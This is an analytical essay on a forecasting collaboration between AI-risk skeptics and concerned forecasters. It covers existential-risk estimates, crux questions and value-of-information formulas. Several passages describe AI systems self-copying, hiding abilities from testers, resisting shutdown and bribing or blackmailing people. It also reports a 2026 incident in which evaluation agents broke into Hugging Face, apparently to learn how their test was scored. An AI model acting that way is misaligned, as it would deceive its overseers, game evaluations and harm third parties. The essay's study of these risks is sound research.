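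"Many" may be an exaggeration, since Rosenberg and colleagues support it with five short remarks, one of which is only that AI will probably have massive power eventually. Gus's comment that skeptics consider 1% a high risk also needs some care, because someone can sincerely think so and still feel quite relaxed about their own forecast. Only three of the eleven skeptics ended with a forecast of existential catastrophe of 1% or more. Gus ended at 0.5%, and two others ended at one in a million.

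The thousand-year survey is better evidence of shared worry. The concerned group's median of 60% for "never" falls within the middle half of the skeptics' answers, so roughly a quarter or more of the skeptics saw at least a 40% chance of a bad outcome. These skeptics were at least as worried about the whole period as the median concerned participant. But the groups still differed, since the skeptics' median of 70% was higher than at least three quarters of the concerned group's answers.

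Public summaries of this result can easily leave out what the 30% covers and who gave it. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from a nonprofit that gives career advice, reported that even skeptics saw a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over a thousand years. Unlike the tournament's definition of catastrophe, the 30% also includes a world in which nobody dies because of AI but the median country's life rating is 3.9. The newsletter also lists the figure after the tournament's medians for experts and superforecasters, without explaining that it comes from eleven people in a different study. A reader could conclude that superforecasters in general expect a 30% chance of mass death.

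So the survey supports a limited version of the claim that the disagreement is about definitions. If two people argue about whether AI is "a serious danger" without specifying a date or a kind of harm, they may well agree. The skeptic who denies it might be thinking of extinction by 2100, while the concerned participant who affirms it might be including surveillance states in 2300. But the collaboration's central question fixed the date and the harm, and the groups' odds still differed by a factor of 208. How bad the harm will be and when it will come are matters of fact, so rewording could not reconcile forecasts of 12% and 0.02% that AI will intentionally kill everyone.

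### What the shared worry means for policy

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, said of the thousand-year result that if even skeptics aren't confident AI will go well and only expect the trouble to take longer, both sides have reason to take many of the same precautions, though with different urgency. Karger saw good and bad news in the result. If the skeptics are right, there is much more time to work out what to do with powerful AI, but both groups still expect AI to become able to do many of the things people do now.

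Karger had earlier explained more generally how to use such forecasts. Ratios matter to someone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the damage it would do, because a tenfold difference in probability becomes a tenfold difference in expected damage. Percentage points matter to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level, such as 5%. The skeptics would say the world already meets that target for existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned group would say the world misses it by 15 points. Both groups think the world misses the target for the six bad outcomes by 2100.

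One skeptic, who seemed to be thinking in terms of such a limit, wrote that policymakers should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. With eight billion people alive, the 1% chance amounts to an average of 48 million deaths and the 25% chance to 1.2 billion. Anyone who compares costs and benefits would be willing to pay 25 times as much to prevent the second, but might still think the first deserved a very large effort.

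Karger suggests trying a decision with both groups' numbers to see whether the answer changes. Suppose a safety program would remove a tenth of the risk of existential catastrophe this century, and count such a catastrophe as eight billion deaths. The program would save 960,000 lives on average using the skeptics' final median estimate of the risk, and 160 million using the concerned group's. If it cost $10 billion, that would be about $10,000 per life for the skeptics and about $60 for the concerned group. American government agencies commonly accept costs of around $10 million per life saved, so both groups should support the program. Now suppose the same reduction required slowing AI development so much that it cost the world $50 trillion. The cost per life would be about $52 million for the skeptics and about $300,000 for the concerned group, so by the same standard only the concerned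 group should support it.

These figures are invented, and they leave out future generations. Counting them would make both programs look better. But the figures show how the same disagreement can be irrelevant to cheap measures and decisive for expensive ones. The superforecaster who thought the study counted heavily against the concerned side's arguments made a similar point in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. They wrote that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction probably justifies spending a small part of the world's income on prevention, and that current spending is nowhere near that. In a later comment, they added that calling superforecasters "unpersuaded" was a little misleading, since their forecasts were high enough to justify worrying about AI.

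The differences in timing and severity matter more when money or attention is short. A government that discounts future harms by 2% a year values a harm 200 years from now at about a fiftieth of the same harm today, so the skeptics' later risks would count for very little. The two groups might also want protection from different things. The bad outcome the skeptics consider most likely before 2100 is people using AI to do great harm without causing extinction or halving the population. The survey's example is a surveillance state. The concerned group thinks the most likely bad outcome is AI killing everyone. A powerful international authority that monitored all advanced computing might reduce the danger of extinction while making the danger of people misusing AI worse.

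Karger has suggested, when discussing the tournament, that people who disagree about the size of the risk may still agree about policies, grants or what to debate now. This survey can't settle that, because participants gave only their expectations of what would happen, not their views on what anyone should do about it.

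## The search for questions that would settle the dispute by 2030

The two groups in the collaboration may disagree about 2100 because they expect different things from the next few years. Suppose the concerned participants expect AI systems to start evading human control by 2030 and the skeptics don't, but both groups think this would mean serious danger. By 2030 one side would turn out to be wrong, and its forecast for 2100 should move toward the other side's. Much of the collaboration was a search for such cruxes. The search also produced evidence about wording, because participants didn't always interpret the dozens of new questions the same way.

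### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and the institute's staff suggested about 250 cruxes, mostly in calls and forum threads. Every two weeks the staff picked about eleven of the most promising, quickly turned them into forecasting questions and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. This produced 33 questions. The staff then wrote four questions more carefully and asked everyone to spend about an hour on each and give written reasons.

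Three of the four in-depth questions run to 2030. One is about what METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, will find. Another is whether AI will cause two disasters, the second larger than the first. The third is whether the American government will adopt policies from a list of twelve by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The fourth, on economic growth, runs to 2070.

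The three questions for 2030 had also appeared in ten-minute versions with slightly different wording, so the two sets of answers can be compared.

| Median chance of a yes by 2030 | Concerned, ten minutes | Concerned, one hour | Skeptics, ten minutes | Skeptics, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds three dangerous abilities | 40% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI causes two disasters of growing size | 9% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
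| US adopts policies from the list | 65% | 36% | 15% | 50% |

On the policies, the skeptics' median was below the concerned group's in the ten-minute version and above it in the longer one. The ten-minute version required four policies and the longer one five, which could explain why the concerned group's median fell but not why the skeptics' more than tripled. Governments were starting to pay attention to AI that spring. The medians also partly compare different people, because not everyone answered the short versions. Still, a ten-minute forecast here seems worth little on its own.

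Even the direction of an effect could change. Assuming that the two disasters happened, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was 37% after ten minutes. After an hour it was 17%, lower than the group's forecast without any disasters. One concerned participant gave 90% and another 6%. In May the staff clarified that the longer version used much the same test as the main question for whether AI had caused an event. Drone attacks in Ukraine would not count, but a terrorist's biological weapon would if advanced AI had made it much more dangerous. Some of the spread may therefore come from people picturing different disasters.

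### How much an answer would teach one person

For each question, participants gave the chance of a yes and their forecast of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The institute calculated their forecast after a no. Call the current forecast p, the chance of a yes c, the forecast after a yes y and the forecast after a no n. Then:

n = (p − c × y) / (1 − c)

The formula works because the two later forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the current one. Suppose Tom's current forecast is 20%. He sees a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise his forecast to 28% if it did. If it did not, his forecast would have to fall to about 15.7%. These figures come from an example by Rosenberg and colleagues.

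Some people gave answers that contradicted each other. If Anna's current forecast is 5%, she can't also see a 50% chance of a yes and a 20% chance of catastrophe after it, because those two numbers imply a risk of at least 10%. The institute asked people to correct such answers and dropped the six sets, out of 647, that remained contradictory. It dropped seven more because they implied that catastrophe was certain or impossible after a no.

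The value of information is how much a person expects an answer to improve their forecast of catastrophe. The institute measured improvement with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the right forecast is x and someone is still using p, switching to x improves their expected score by:

D(x, p) = x × log(x / p) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x) / (1 − p))

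This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the forecasts are equal and grows as they move apart. The value of information is its average over the two answers:

Value of information = c × D(y, p) + (1 − c) × D(n, p)

Tom's divergence is about 0.0080 after a yes and 0.0027 after a no, using base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the institute's figures. Weighting these at 35% and 65% gives the question about self-copying AI a value of 0.0045. A question whose answer told him for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have the maximum value, 0.217. The self-copying question therefore has about 2% of the maximum value, which is fairly good by the study's standards.

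The maximum depends heavily on a person's starting forecast. It is 0.244 for someone at 25%, about 70 times the 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. A skeptic at 0.1% is already almost sure what will happen, so even a perfect question would probably just confirm it. The same arithmetic limits how often skeptics can expect to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of news that would raise their forecast to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. For news that would raise it to 20%, the limit is 0.5%. Skeptics could be very open to persuasion and still score low on this measure, because they don't expect the event that would persuade them to happen.

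Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But their formula gives the second move a divergence about nine times as large. The first move scores higher only when each divergence is expressed as a share of its maximum, at about 5% compared with 0.8%. These shares are therefore more useful than the raw values for comparing the two groups.

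By that measure, the median participant's own best question was worth 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because each person's best question was picked from more than 30 rough answers, which favors answers that were too high by chance. The best single question for a whole group was worth less. Excluding questions about whether trusted experts would change their minds, no question for 2030 was worth much more than 2% to the median person in either group.

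Rosenberg and colleagues also write that any one question could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups. They support this with the figures for each participant's best question, but those figures measure how much each participant would learn from the answer. Two people can both learn a lot and still disagree as much as before.

### Whether an answer would bring two people together

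The value of discrimination measures that directly. It starts with the divergence between two people's current forecasts, counted in both directions, and subtracts the divergence they can expect once they know the answer. If their forecasts are a and b:

Disagreement = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

Value of discrimination = disagreement now − [w × disagreement after a yes + (1 − w) × disagreement after a no]

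The weight w is a compromise between the probabilities that the two people give to a yes. It is the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product), converted back to a probability. A question has a positive value if its answer is expected to bring the two people closer, and a negative value if it is expected to drive them apart.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two invented people who disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive.

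| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 99% | 1% |
| AI doom | 60% | 1% |
| AI doom if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| AI doom if AGI does not arrive | 60% | 0.4% |

If Alice is right, Bob would improve his expected score by 0.91 by adopting her forecast. If Bob is right, Alice would gain 0.37 by adopting his. Their disagreement is the sum, 1.28. If AGI arrives, both say 60% and the disagreement is zero. If it doesn't, Alice stays at 60%, Bob falls to 0.4%, and the disagreement rises to about 1.53. Alice's odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the compromise probability is 50%. The expected disagreement once the question resolves is therefore about 0.77, and the question's value is the expected reduction, 0.52.

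A question works best when two people disagree about the answer but agree on what each answer would mean. In the table, Alice oddly expects doom just as strongly without AGI as with it. If she agreed with Bob on 0.4% for the case without AGI, her total would still be about 59%, because she is almost certain that AGI will arrive, but either answer to whether it arrives would then end the dispute completely.

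The 50% also isn't what either Alice or Bob believes. Alice expects to be proved right and the disagreement to almost vanish. Bob expects no AGI, which would raise the disagreement from 1.28 to about 1.5. "In expectation" here means according to a compromise that both would reject.

### What METR might find

The study's most promising question for narrowing disagreement was whether METR, or a project with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can make workable plans for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being deactivated outside a controlled environment. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question was expected to remove the most disagreement. The next best question, about AI writing and releasing better AI without permission, came first for seven pairs.

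The concerned group's median chance of a yes was 25%, and the skeptics' was 1%. After a yes, the skeptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold to 1%, though an appendix gives a smaller change for the typical skeptic, from 0.1% to 0.25%. Nine of the eleven skeptics would become more worried, and the other two would not change their forecasts.

The study's middle pair for this question was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

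| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would therefore widen the gap between Blake and Yael, and a no would narrow it. The compromise chance of a yes is about 22%, so a no gets more weight in the expected change. The expected fall in their disagreement is 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues present as a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points. They seem to have applied a percentage calculated on a logarithmic measure to the gap in points. Weighting the gaps after a yes and after a no by their probabilities gives about 21.7 points, a fall of one point. By either calculation, most of the disagreement would remain.

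Even that one point of expected convergence depends on using the compromise probability of a yes. Yael's forecasts after a yes and a no average 22.9%, the current figure, when weighted by Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes. The gap is expected to narrow because the compromise gives a no more weight than Yael does. The expected gap falls by almost two points if Blake is right that a yes has only a 15% chance, but doesn't fall at all if Yael is right.

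The convergence therefore comes mostly from the concerned participants becoming less worried if several more years pass without these abilities appearing. The two groups' median chances of a yes are 25% and 1%, and the compromise between them is only about 5.5%. A yes would matter more to the skeptics, but they hardly expect one. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' value of information using the concerned participants' chances of a yes, the median became about 120 times as large, and the question rose from eighth place to second.

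The two groups would still disagree widely if the METR question resolved yes. Conditional on a yes, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 25%, and the skeptics' was 1%. This 25-fold difference is much smaller than the usual one of more than a hundredfold, but the gap is still 24 percentage points. The groups disagree about both what METR is likely to find and how much danger those findings would indicate.

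### Who decides what counts

The institute's rules for the METR question fill about half a page. The abilities must appear in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. The evaluator decides by its own standards what "effective" means. If several evaluators disagree, a panel tries to work out what most of them believe. Another panel, from Open Philanthropy or a similar organization, decides which evaluators have aims close enough to METR's.

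These rules specify who decides, but participants couldn't know how strict those people would be. Ash, a skeptic, could imagine a model meeting the conditions "in an underwhelming way" and said part of the decision was subjective. Eve, another skeptic, thought safety organizations would have strong incentives to conclude the event had technically occurred. Blake thought the question was mostly about whether an evaluator could, under realistic conditions, push a model into behavior that looked like a possible problem. Blake would have given a probability far below 15% if the question had been about a model doing these things unprompted in the real world.

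In the concerned group, Zoe and Stella gave relatively low chances because they took the third ability seriously. Zoe thought a model would probably have to keep some copies running undetected, which would be hard because commercial data centers keep so many records. Wesley, also in this group, said their own forecast depended heavily on what a model had to do to "resist shutdown".

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the same condition ambiguous. It could mean that a model keeps spare copies with several ordinary hosting companies, so that others take over when one is switched off, or that it breaks into secured private computing centers and runs there. The reader thought the second would take a team of human engineers and be much harder than the other two abilities.

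These different readings probably hid some of the groups' disagreement about the chance of a yes. Some of the skeptics with the highest forecasts had a weak, technical yes in mind, while some of the concerned participants with the lowest forecasts had a demanding one. If everyone had used the demanding version, Blake and perhaps Ash would have given much lower numbers. Zoe and Stella were already using it, so the gap between 25% and 1% could have been wider.

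### Different events behind the same yes

Ambiguity can have the opposite effect on forecasts that assume a question has resolved yes. Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of the study, pointed out that people's expectations about AI affect how they imagine that happening. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that resists powerful governments trying to turn it off, while someone who thinks it is safe may picture a harmless system that meets the question's criteria on a technicality. Their forecasts will then differ, even if they would react the same way to either event.

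Suppose Anna and Tom both think a technical pass would mean a 4% chance of doom and an alarming demonstration a 40% chance. Anna thinks a yes would have a 90% chance of being a technical pass, and Tom thinks 50%. Anna's forecast of doom after a yes is therefore 7.6%, and Tom's is 22%. They will agree once they know which event has occurred, even though their forecasts make them appear to disagree about how dangerous a yes would be.

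That gap reflects a substantive disagreement about AI if Anna and Tom both know that the rules cover the two kinds of event but disagree about which is more likely. If Anna takes "evade being deactivated" to include a technical pass and Tom takes it to exclude one, part of the gap is verbal, and a clearer question would remove that part. The institute did not ask people to split their forecast of a yes by kind of event, so the numbers can't be used to tell these cases apart.

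The written reasons help a little. Kim, a skeptic, said the answer depended on whether the result was real or just passed "a toy model threshold". Assuming a real one, Kim called a self-spreading AI virus incredibly scary and raised the forecast from 0.02% to 5%. Gus, also a skeptic, assumed a strong result too and went from 0.5% to 5%. Both clearly had a serious result in mind, yet they stopped well below the concerned group's median of 25%, so the remaining gap seems substantive, at least for them.

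James, another skeptic, imagined a weaker event. A model might have the abilities "only barely" or might show them in a test but never use them outside it, and the question could resolve yes without the model harming anyone or improving itself. James also expected a yes to make people work harder on safety.

The concerned participants were also divided. Eight would become more worried after a yes, and three would become less worried. Ume, whose forecast would fall from 60% to 3%, reasoned that a clever model with bad intentions would probably hide such abilities from its testers, so a model that openly demonstrated them was likely to be on our side. Zoe would be slightly reassured because a yes would mean that somebody was testing models well enough to find the problem. Riley thought a yes would bring both a better policy response and a faster arrival of dangerous AI, and couldn't tell which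 would matter more.

The instruction to assume a yes was ambiguous. Participants could consider how the event would change the risk if everything else stayed the same, or what they could infer from it about the world in 2030. These two readings can lead to opposite forecasts. Strict AI regulation might reduce the risk, but a government might have passed it only because something frightening had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most people answered the second question. Someone who answered the first could appear to disagree with the others about regulation while sharing all their expectations.

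### Six questions that moved neither median

For six of the ten-minute questions, the value of information was zero for the median person in both groups.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned median chance | Skeptical median chance |
|---|---|---|
| US requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% |
| Four peer-reviewed studies show AI pursuing resources or survival as a means to other goals | 65% | 14% |
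| At least 40% of a panel from other sciences agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would do this | 50% | 30% |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% |
| One US party's voters are twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |

The two sides' probabilities differ most on the question about testing, by 70 percentage points, but the answer would not change the median person's forecast of existential catastrophe on either side. Strong disagreement about the next few years need not explain disagreement about 2100.

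When a group had an even number of answers, the institute seems to have taken the lower of the two middle values as the median, so a question could score zero even if half the group would have changed their forecast because of it.

Economic growth does seem irrelevant to the dispute. Some participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk. Others pointed out that the American economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s, so they wouldn't learn much about AI from growth at that rate. One participant thought such growth could be either good news, because AI systems would be controlled well enough to be useful, or bad news, because they would be more capable.

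The two questions about resources and survival probably scored low because of their wording more than any lack of interest in the subject. Both groups thought it mattered a great deal whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek power, so a good question about it should have scored well. But Ume thought four peer-reviewed examples wouldn't be hard to produce, and Gus had already reviewed one paper claiming to have found one. Wesley asked who would judge what counted and called the resulting forecast "essentially meaningless". Questions about the same worry scored higher when they described something more serious, such as METR's three abilities or a developer shutting down an expensive system that had tried to gain power.

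Rosenberg and colleagues say that better questions may exist. They also say theirs explained so little partly because 2030 is only seven years into a 77-year forecast, and partly because there is a limit to how much someone at 0.1% can expect their forecast to change. They never asked what people would think if several surprising events happened together. The effects of separate questions can't simply be added, because if METR finds all three abilities, AI is also more likely to be writing better AI.

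### Answers since 2023

One of the ten-minute questions was whether, by 2030, AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median forecast was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the skeptics. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI had published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

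The skeptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group had, although in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters had expected slower progress on mathematics tests than the experts had. This is only one question, and people spent ten minutes on it, but the result doesn't fit the idea that skeptics always expect less from AI.

The question was also expected to do almost nothing to settle the dispute. Six of the nine skeptics who answered said that a yes wouldn't change their forecast of catastrophe, while seven of the eight concerned participants said it would make them more worried. The value of discrimination was slightly negative, which means the answer was expected to widen the gap between the groups slightly. After a yes, the median forecast of existential catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics, the same as their final forecasts.

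We can't infer from the 2023 forecasts how the participants feel about what happened. Lawsen's point applies here too. A skeptic who assumed the answer would be yes may have imagined a mathematician getting a useful suggestion from a chatbot, which would have counted if it supplied the key pieces of the solution. The same person may see thousands of agents solving the problem in less than four days quite differently.

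The METR question could still resolve yes by the end of 2030. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This is closer to what the concerned participants feared than anything in the 2023 discussions, but a yes requires a finding that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and survive attempts to deactivate them, and a break-in alone doesn't establish all three.

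The attack is more directly relevant to the question about shutting down an expensive system, where the concerned group's median was 30% and the skeptics' was 5%. The rules list several kinds of power-seeking behavior, including autonomous hacking. A strict reader could object that agents in a hacking test were not acting autonomously, even if nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A yes also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system afterwards, and ending a test run might not count. Participants in 2023 could pass over such details in ten minutes, but these details would now decide the answer.

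Evaluators also still have trouble interpreting evaluations. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the institute, that asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen to AI progress and society under several hypothetical conditions. METR ran the survey because people still disagreed considerably about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research implied.

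The Forecasting Research Institute has also continued to ask a larger panel conditional questions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it surveyed the panel in May and June and asked for many of the forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress. The answers can be used to estimate part of the extra risk that fast progress would bring. Describing a whole scenario could also reduce the problem Lawsen noticed, because it leaves people less room to imagine for themselves what a yes would involve.

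Some problems of wording remain. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the panel, objected that a report had presented answers about scenarios as probabilities. The respondents had apparently predicted how other people would later judge the scenarios. Such a prediction differs from a probability in the way that a candidate's predicted share of the vote differs from the chance of winning. The institute changed the report's wording.

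A survey of the original 22 participants would be a more direct test. The institute could describe the same two events to everyone, the fluid-flow proof and the attack on Hugging Face, and ask how much either had changed their forecast of existential catastrophe. If skeptics and concerned participants changed their forecasts by similar amounts, some of the differences in their 2023 conditional forecasts probably came from picturing different events. If they still reacted differently, the wording of the old questions could not explain the difference.

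## Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on what it brings

In the collaboration, both groups thought that somebody would probably develop "powerful AI" by 2100, but they expected very different things to follow, which is roughly the reverse of a verbal dispute. The survey on long-term outcomes defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics' median probability that it would be developed by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

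The survey also asked by what year, if ever, participants expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. To count, AI would have to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that these three saw less than a 50% chance of it ever happening.

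The exact size of the gap means little because, in groups this small, one or two people's dates determine the median. But the skeptics' two medians imply centuries between powerful AI and the loss of human control, while the concerned group seems to expect both before the middle of this century.

Forecasters may still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, and the institute did not ask them for a date. If Tom expects it in 2035 and Anna expects it in 2090, both can give it a 90% chance by 2100. The 90% and 88% appear to have been calculated by subtracting from 100% each group's median probability that nobody develops powerful AI.

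### Why the skeptics expect a long wait

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for an explanation in the skeptics' written reasons and in three follow-up calls. One reason the skeptics gave was the "long tail" of important tasks that still need people after AI has mastered most others, as happened with self-driving cars. The definition of powerful AI allows this, because people could still be better than AI in almost 5% of domains.

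Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 95 days of the work almost instantly. The project now takes about five days, so research goes about 20 times as fast. Tom and Anna could agree that AI can do this but disagree about what matters most. Tom might see the beginning of an explosion in technology, while Anna might notice that no project can finish without people, who can still refuse to take part.

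Skeptics also expected robots to lag behind. They mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is often easier to automate than the movement and perception that people manage without effort. An AI system that could outthink everyone might still need people to run its mines and power stations. Ash, a skeptic, thought most routes to extinction were doubtful without huge advances in robotics, partly from knowing how hard it is to keep machines running.

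One of the ten-minute questions, whether an AI system would be able to assemble a detailed model car from ordinary instructions by 2030, provides a rough check on this argument. Flint, the middle skeptic when ranked by how much the answer would matter, gave this a 75% chance, but would keep the same 1.1% forecast of existential catastrophe either way. Building a model car is much easier than running a mine, so Flint could still think that robotics matters. But early signs of better robots apparently wouldn't worry the typical skeptic.

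Other skeptics emphasized slow adoption. Blake thought people underestimate how attached others are to old technology. Ash added that anything AI invents, including a weapon, takes time to build and deploy. Two skeptics expected training on text to bring limited gains, and said they would change their views on progress if AI could learn from sensory data the way people do.

The skeptics also thought it much more likely that people would develop powerful AI without using it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or because society decided against it. Their median for this was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Dividing each median by that group's probability of powerful AI gives the chance that the technology would remain little used if somebody developed it, which is about 23% for the skeptics and about 5% for the concerned group.

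Leaving out cases where powerful AI is developed but not widely used, the skeptics' forecasts imply about a 70% chance of powerful AI, and the concerned group's imply about 84%. This difference can explain only a little of their disagreement about catastrophe. If the skeptics raised their 70% to 84% and their catastrophe forecast grew in proportion, it would rise from 0.12% to about 0.14%.

### The concerned group's reply

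Concerned participants thought AI would shorten the wait by speeding up AI research. Kim, the skeptic who compared AI with books and computer chips, had a second argument against this. Kim said AI companies employed a few hundred very capable researchers and could already hire many more from the millions of very capable people in the world, but didn't because it would be expensive. AI researchers that cost as much as human ones might therefore change little.

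Xander, the concerned participant who expected AI researchers to be far cheaper than human ones, replied that human researchers are hard to find and train. Xander also pointed out that OpenAI then charged 6 cents for roughly 600 to 700 words from GPT-4. Kim answered that Google had plenty of money and still chose not to hire more researchers. Dean, another skeptic, doubted that OpenAI had enough chips to run millions of copies of GPT-4, or that manufacturers could quickly make even five times as many chips.

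Kim had already accepted that AI systems that did research more cost-effectively than people would be "a different story". But the definition of powerful AI doesn't include cost. A system that beats human researchers would qualify whether it cost 100 times as much to run as they do or a hundredth as much. Kim and Xander could both expect powerful AI while picturing systems with very different running costs.

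Concerned participants also thought AI wouldn't need robots. Quentin suggested it could bribe or blackmail people, or do what it needed entirely through computer systems. A government might also use AI against its enemies and then lose control of it. Ume didn't think more computing power alone would produce superintelligence, but expected that a clever combination of existing methods could if computing power kept growing.

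Participants forecast whether AI would write and release better AI without permission by 2030. Their answers suggest that faster AI research would not settle the disagreement for everyone. Pascal, the median concerned participant when ranked by how much the answer would matter, thought this 75% likely and would raise a 9% forecast of catastrophe only to 10% if it happened, because Pascal already expected it. Ash, the median skeptic, thought it 10% likely and would go from 0.1% to 0.12%, so even an unexpected yes would not make extinction seem much closer to Ash.

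### Economists as judges

In the survey, powerful AI would count as existing if more than 60% of the Clark Center's panel of American economists agreed or strongly agreed with a statement that repeated the definition. The same rule applied to both groups, so Anna and Tom were supposed to predict how the economists would vote, not apply their own definitions of "powerful".

That leaves room for different predictions. One economist might agree once AI had passed enough tests, while another might wait until it had changed wages and employment. Powerful AI could also exist for years before the panel recognized it, because economists who are unsure don't count toward the 60%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) mentions polls in which most members of the same panel were unsure how large AI's effects on growth and unemployment would be.

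The skeptics' 20.4% is a clue to how they understood the term. That outcome would require economists to recognize powerful AI even though hardly anyone was using it. The skeptics who thought this likely must have been thinking of what AI could do, in line with the definition, rather than of AI that had already transformed the economy.

It is harder to infer what the concerned participants had in mind. The definition sets a minimum, so it covers both AI slightly better than people and AI far better than people. Someone who expects AI to pass quickly from one to the other has little reason to distinguish between them. Both groups may therefore have understood "powerful AI" in the same way and disagreed about what would come after it. That seems the likelier explanation, but the evidence is indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study lists the skeptics' long wait among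 the questions that need more research.

Participants are more likely to have understood "displaced humans" differently, because no panel would decide whether it had happened. Some skeptics expected people and AI to merge gradually, which did not fit the survey's questions. Someone who expects this might answer "never", since no separate AI would displace anyone, while someone else might call the same future displacement and give a date. Other skeptics expected AI to remain a tool. If people give the orders and AI does everything else, the two groups could disagree about whether people or AI are the main force. Some of the 405-year difference may therefore come from how participants understood the phrase.

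People who agree on when powerful AI will arrive could still disagree about how dangerous it will be. One skeptic, for example, would be surprised if vastly superintelligent AI did not take power, but expected it to have learned human values from its training.

Still, timing probably matters a lot for forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. Suppose such a catastrophe requires AI to displace humans first, and that the concerned participants are certain AI will do so by 2100 while the skeptics give it a 5% chance. If both groups agreed on the chance of catastrophe after displacement, the concerned group's forecast would be 20 times the skeptics'. The final medians differed by a factor of about 170, so even this extreme difference over timing would leave a large disagreement about what AI does once it has power.

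### When growth is good news and when it is bad

The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. Forecasters estimated the probability that, by 2070, the world economy would produce over 15% more in one year than in any earlier full year, after adjusting for inflation. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about five years. The concerned group's median was 43%, with forecasts from 15% to 75%. The skeptics' median was 2% and their highest forecast was 11.2%, so the ranges did not overlap.

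The skeptics considered powerful AI likely this century but explosive economic growth very unlikely. This is partly because the growth forecast ended in 2070, and powerful AI could arrive later. The larger reason is that they expected adoption to be slow and many tasks to still require humans.

Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Of the 22, ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no effect. Among the concerned participants, five expected higher risk and six expected lower risk. Among the skeptics, five expected higher risk, two expected lower risk, and four expected no effect.

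The table shows two people from each group. Some of the figures follow from the others by the formula for conditional forecasts.

| | Vincent (concerned) | Stella (concerned) | Ash (skeptic) | Dean (skeptic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 15% growth by 2070 | 35% | 52% | 2% | 11% |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 30% | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Catastrophe if growth reaches 15% | 60% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
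| Catastrophe if it does not | 13.9% | 19.8% | 0.09% | 1.04% |

Vincent thought that AI able to transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI able to destroy the world, so rapid economic growth would be a sign that very capable systems existed. But Vincent also thought companies would take a long time to put AI to use, so growth might stay gradual even as AI became very dangerous. This may be why Vincent's forecast remains at 13.9% without rapid growth.

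Stella first noted that the question's rules exclude production by AI that humans do not control, so a yes would mean that people had built enormously productive AI and kept it under control. A catastrophe could still follow if the methods that controlled earlier systems failed on a later one, or if countries used their AI systems in a war, but Stella found these scenarios contrived.

If Vincent overlooked the exclusion, which the quoted explanation does not mention, part of this disagreement is verbal. But Vincent could have read the rule and doubted that control over AI in 2060 would last until 2100. To find out, the institute could have asked both forecasters about growth that included uncontrolled AI. If Stella's forecast conditional on a yes had then risen close to Vincent's, the exclusion would explain most of the difference.

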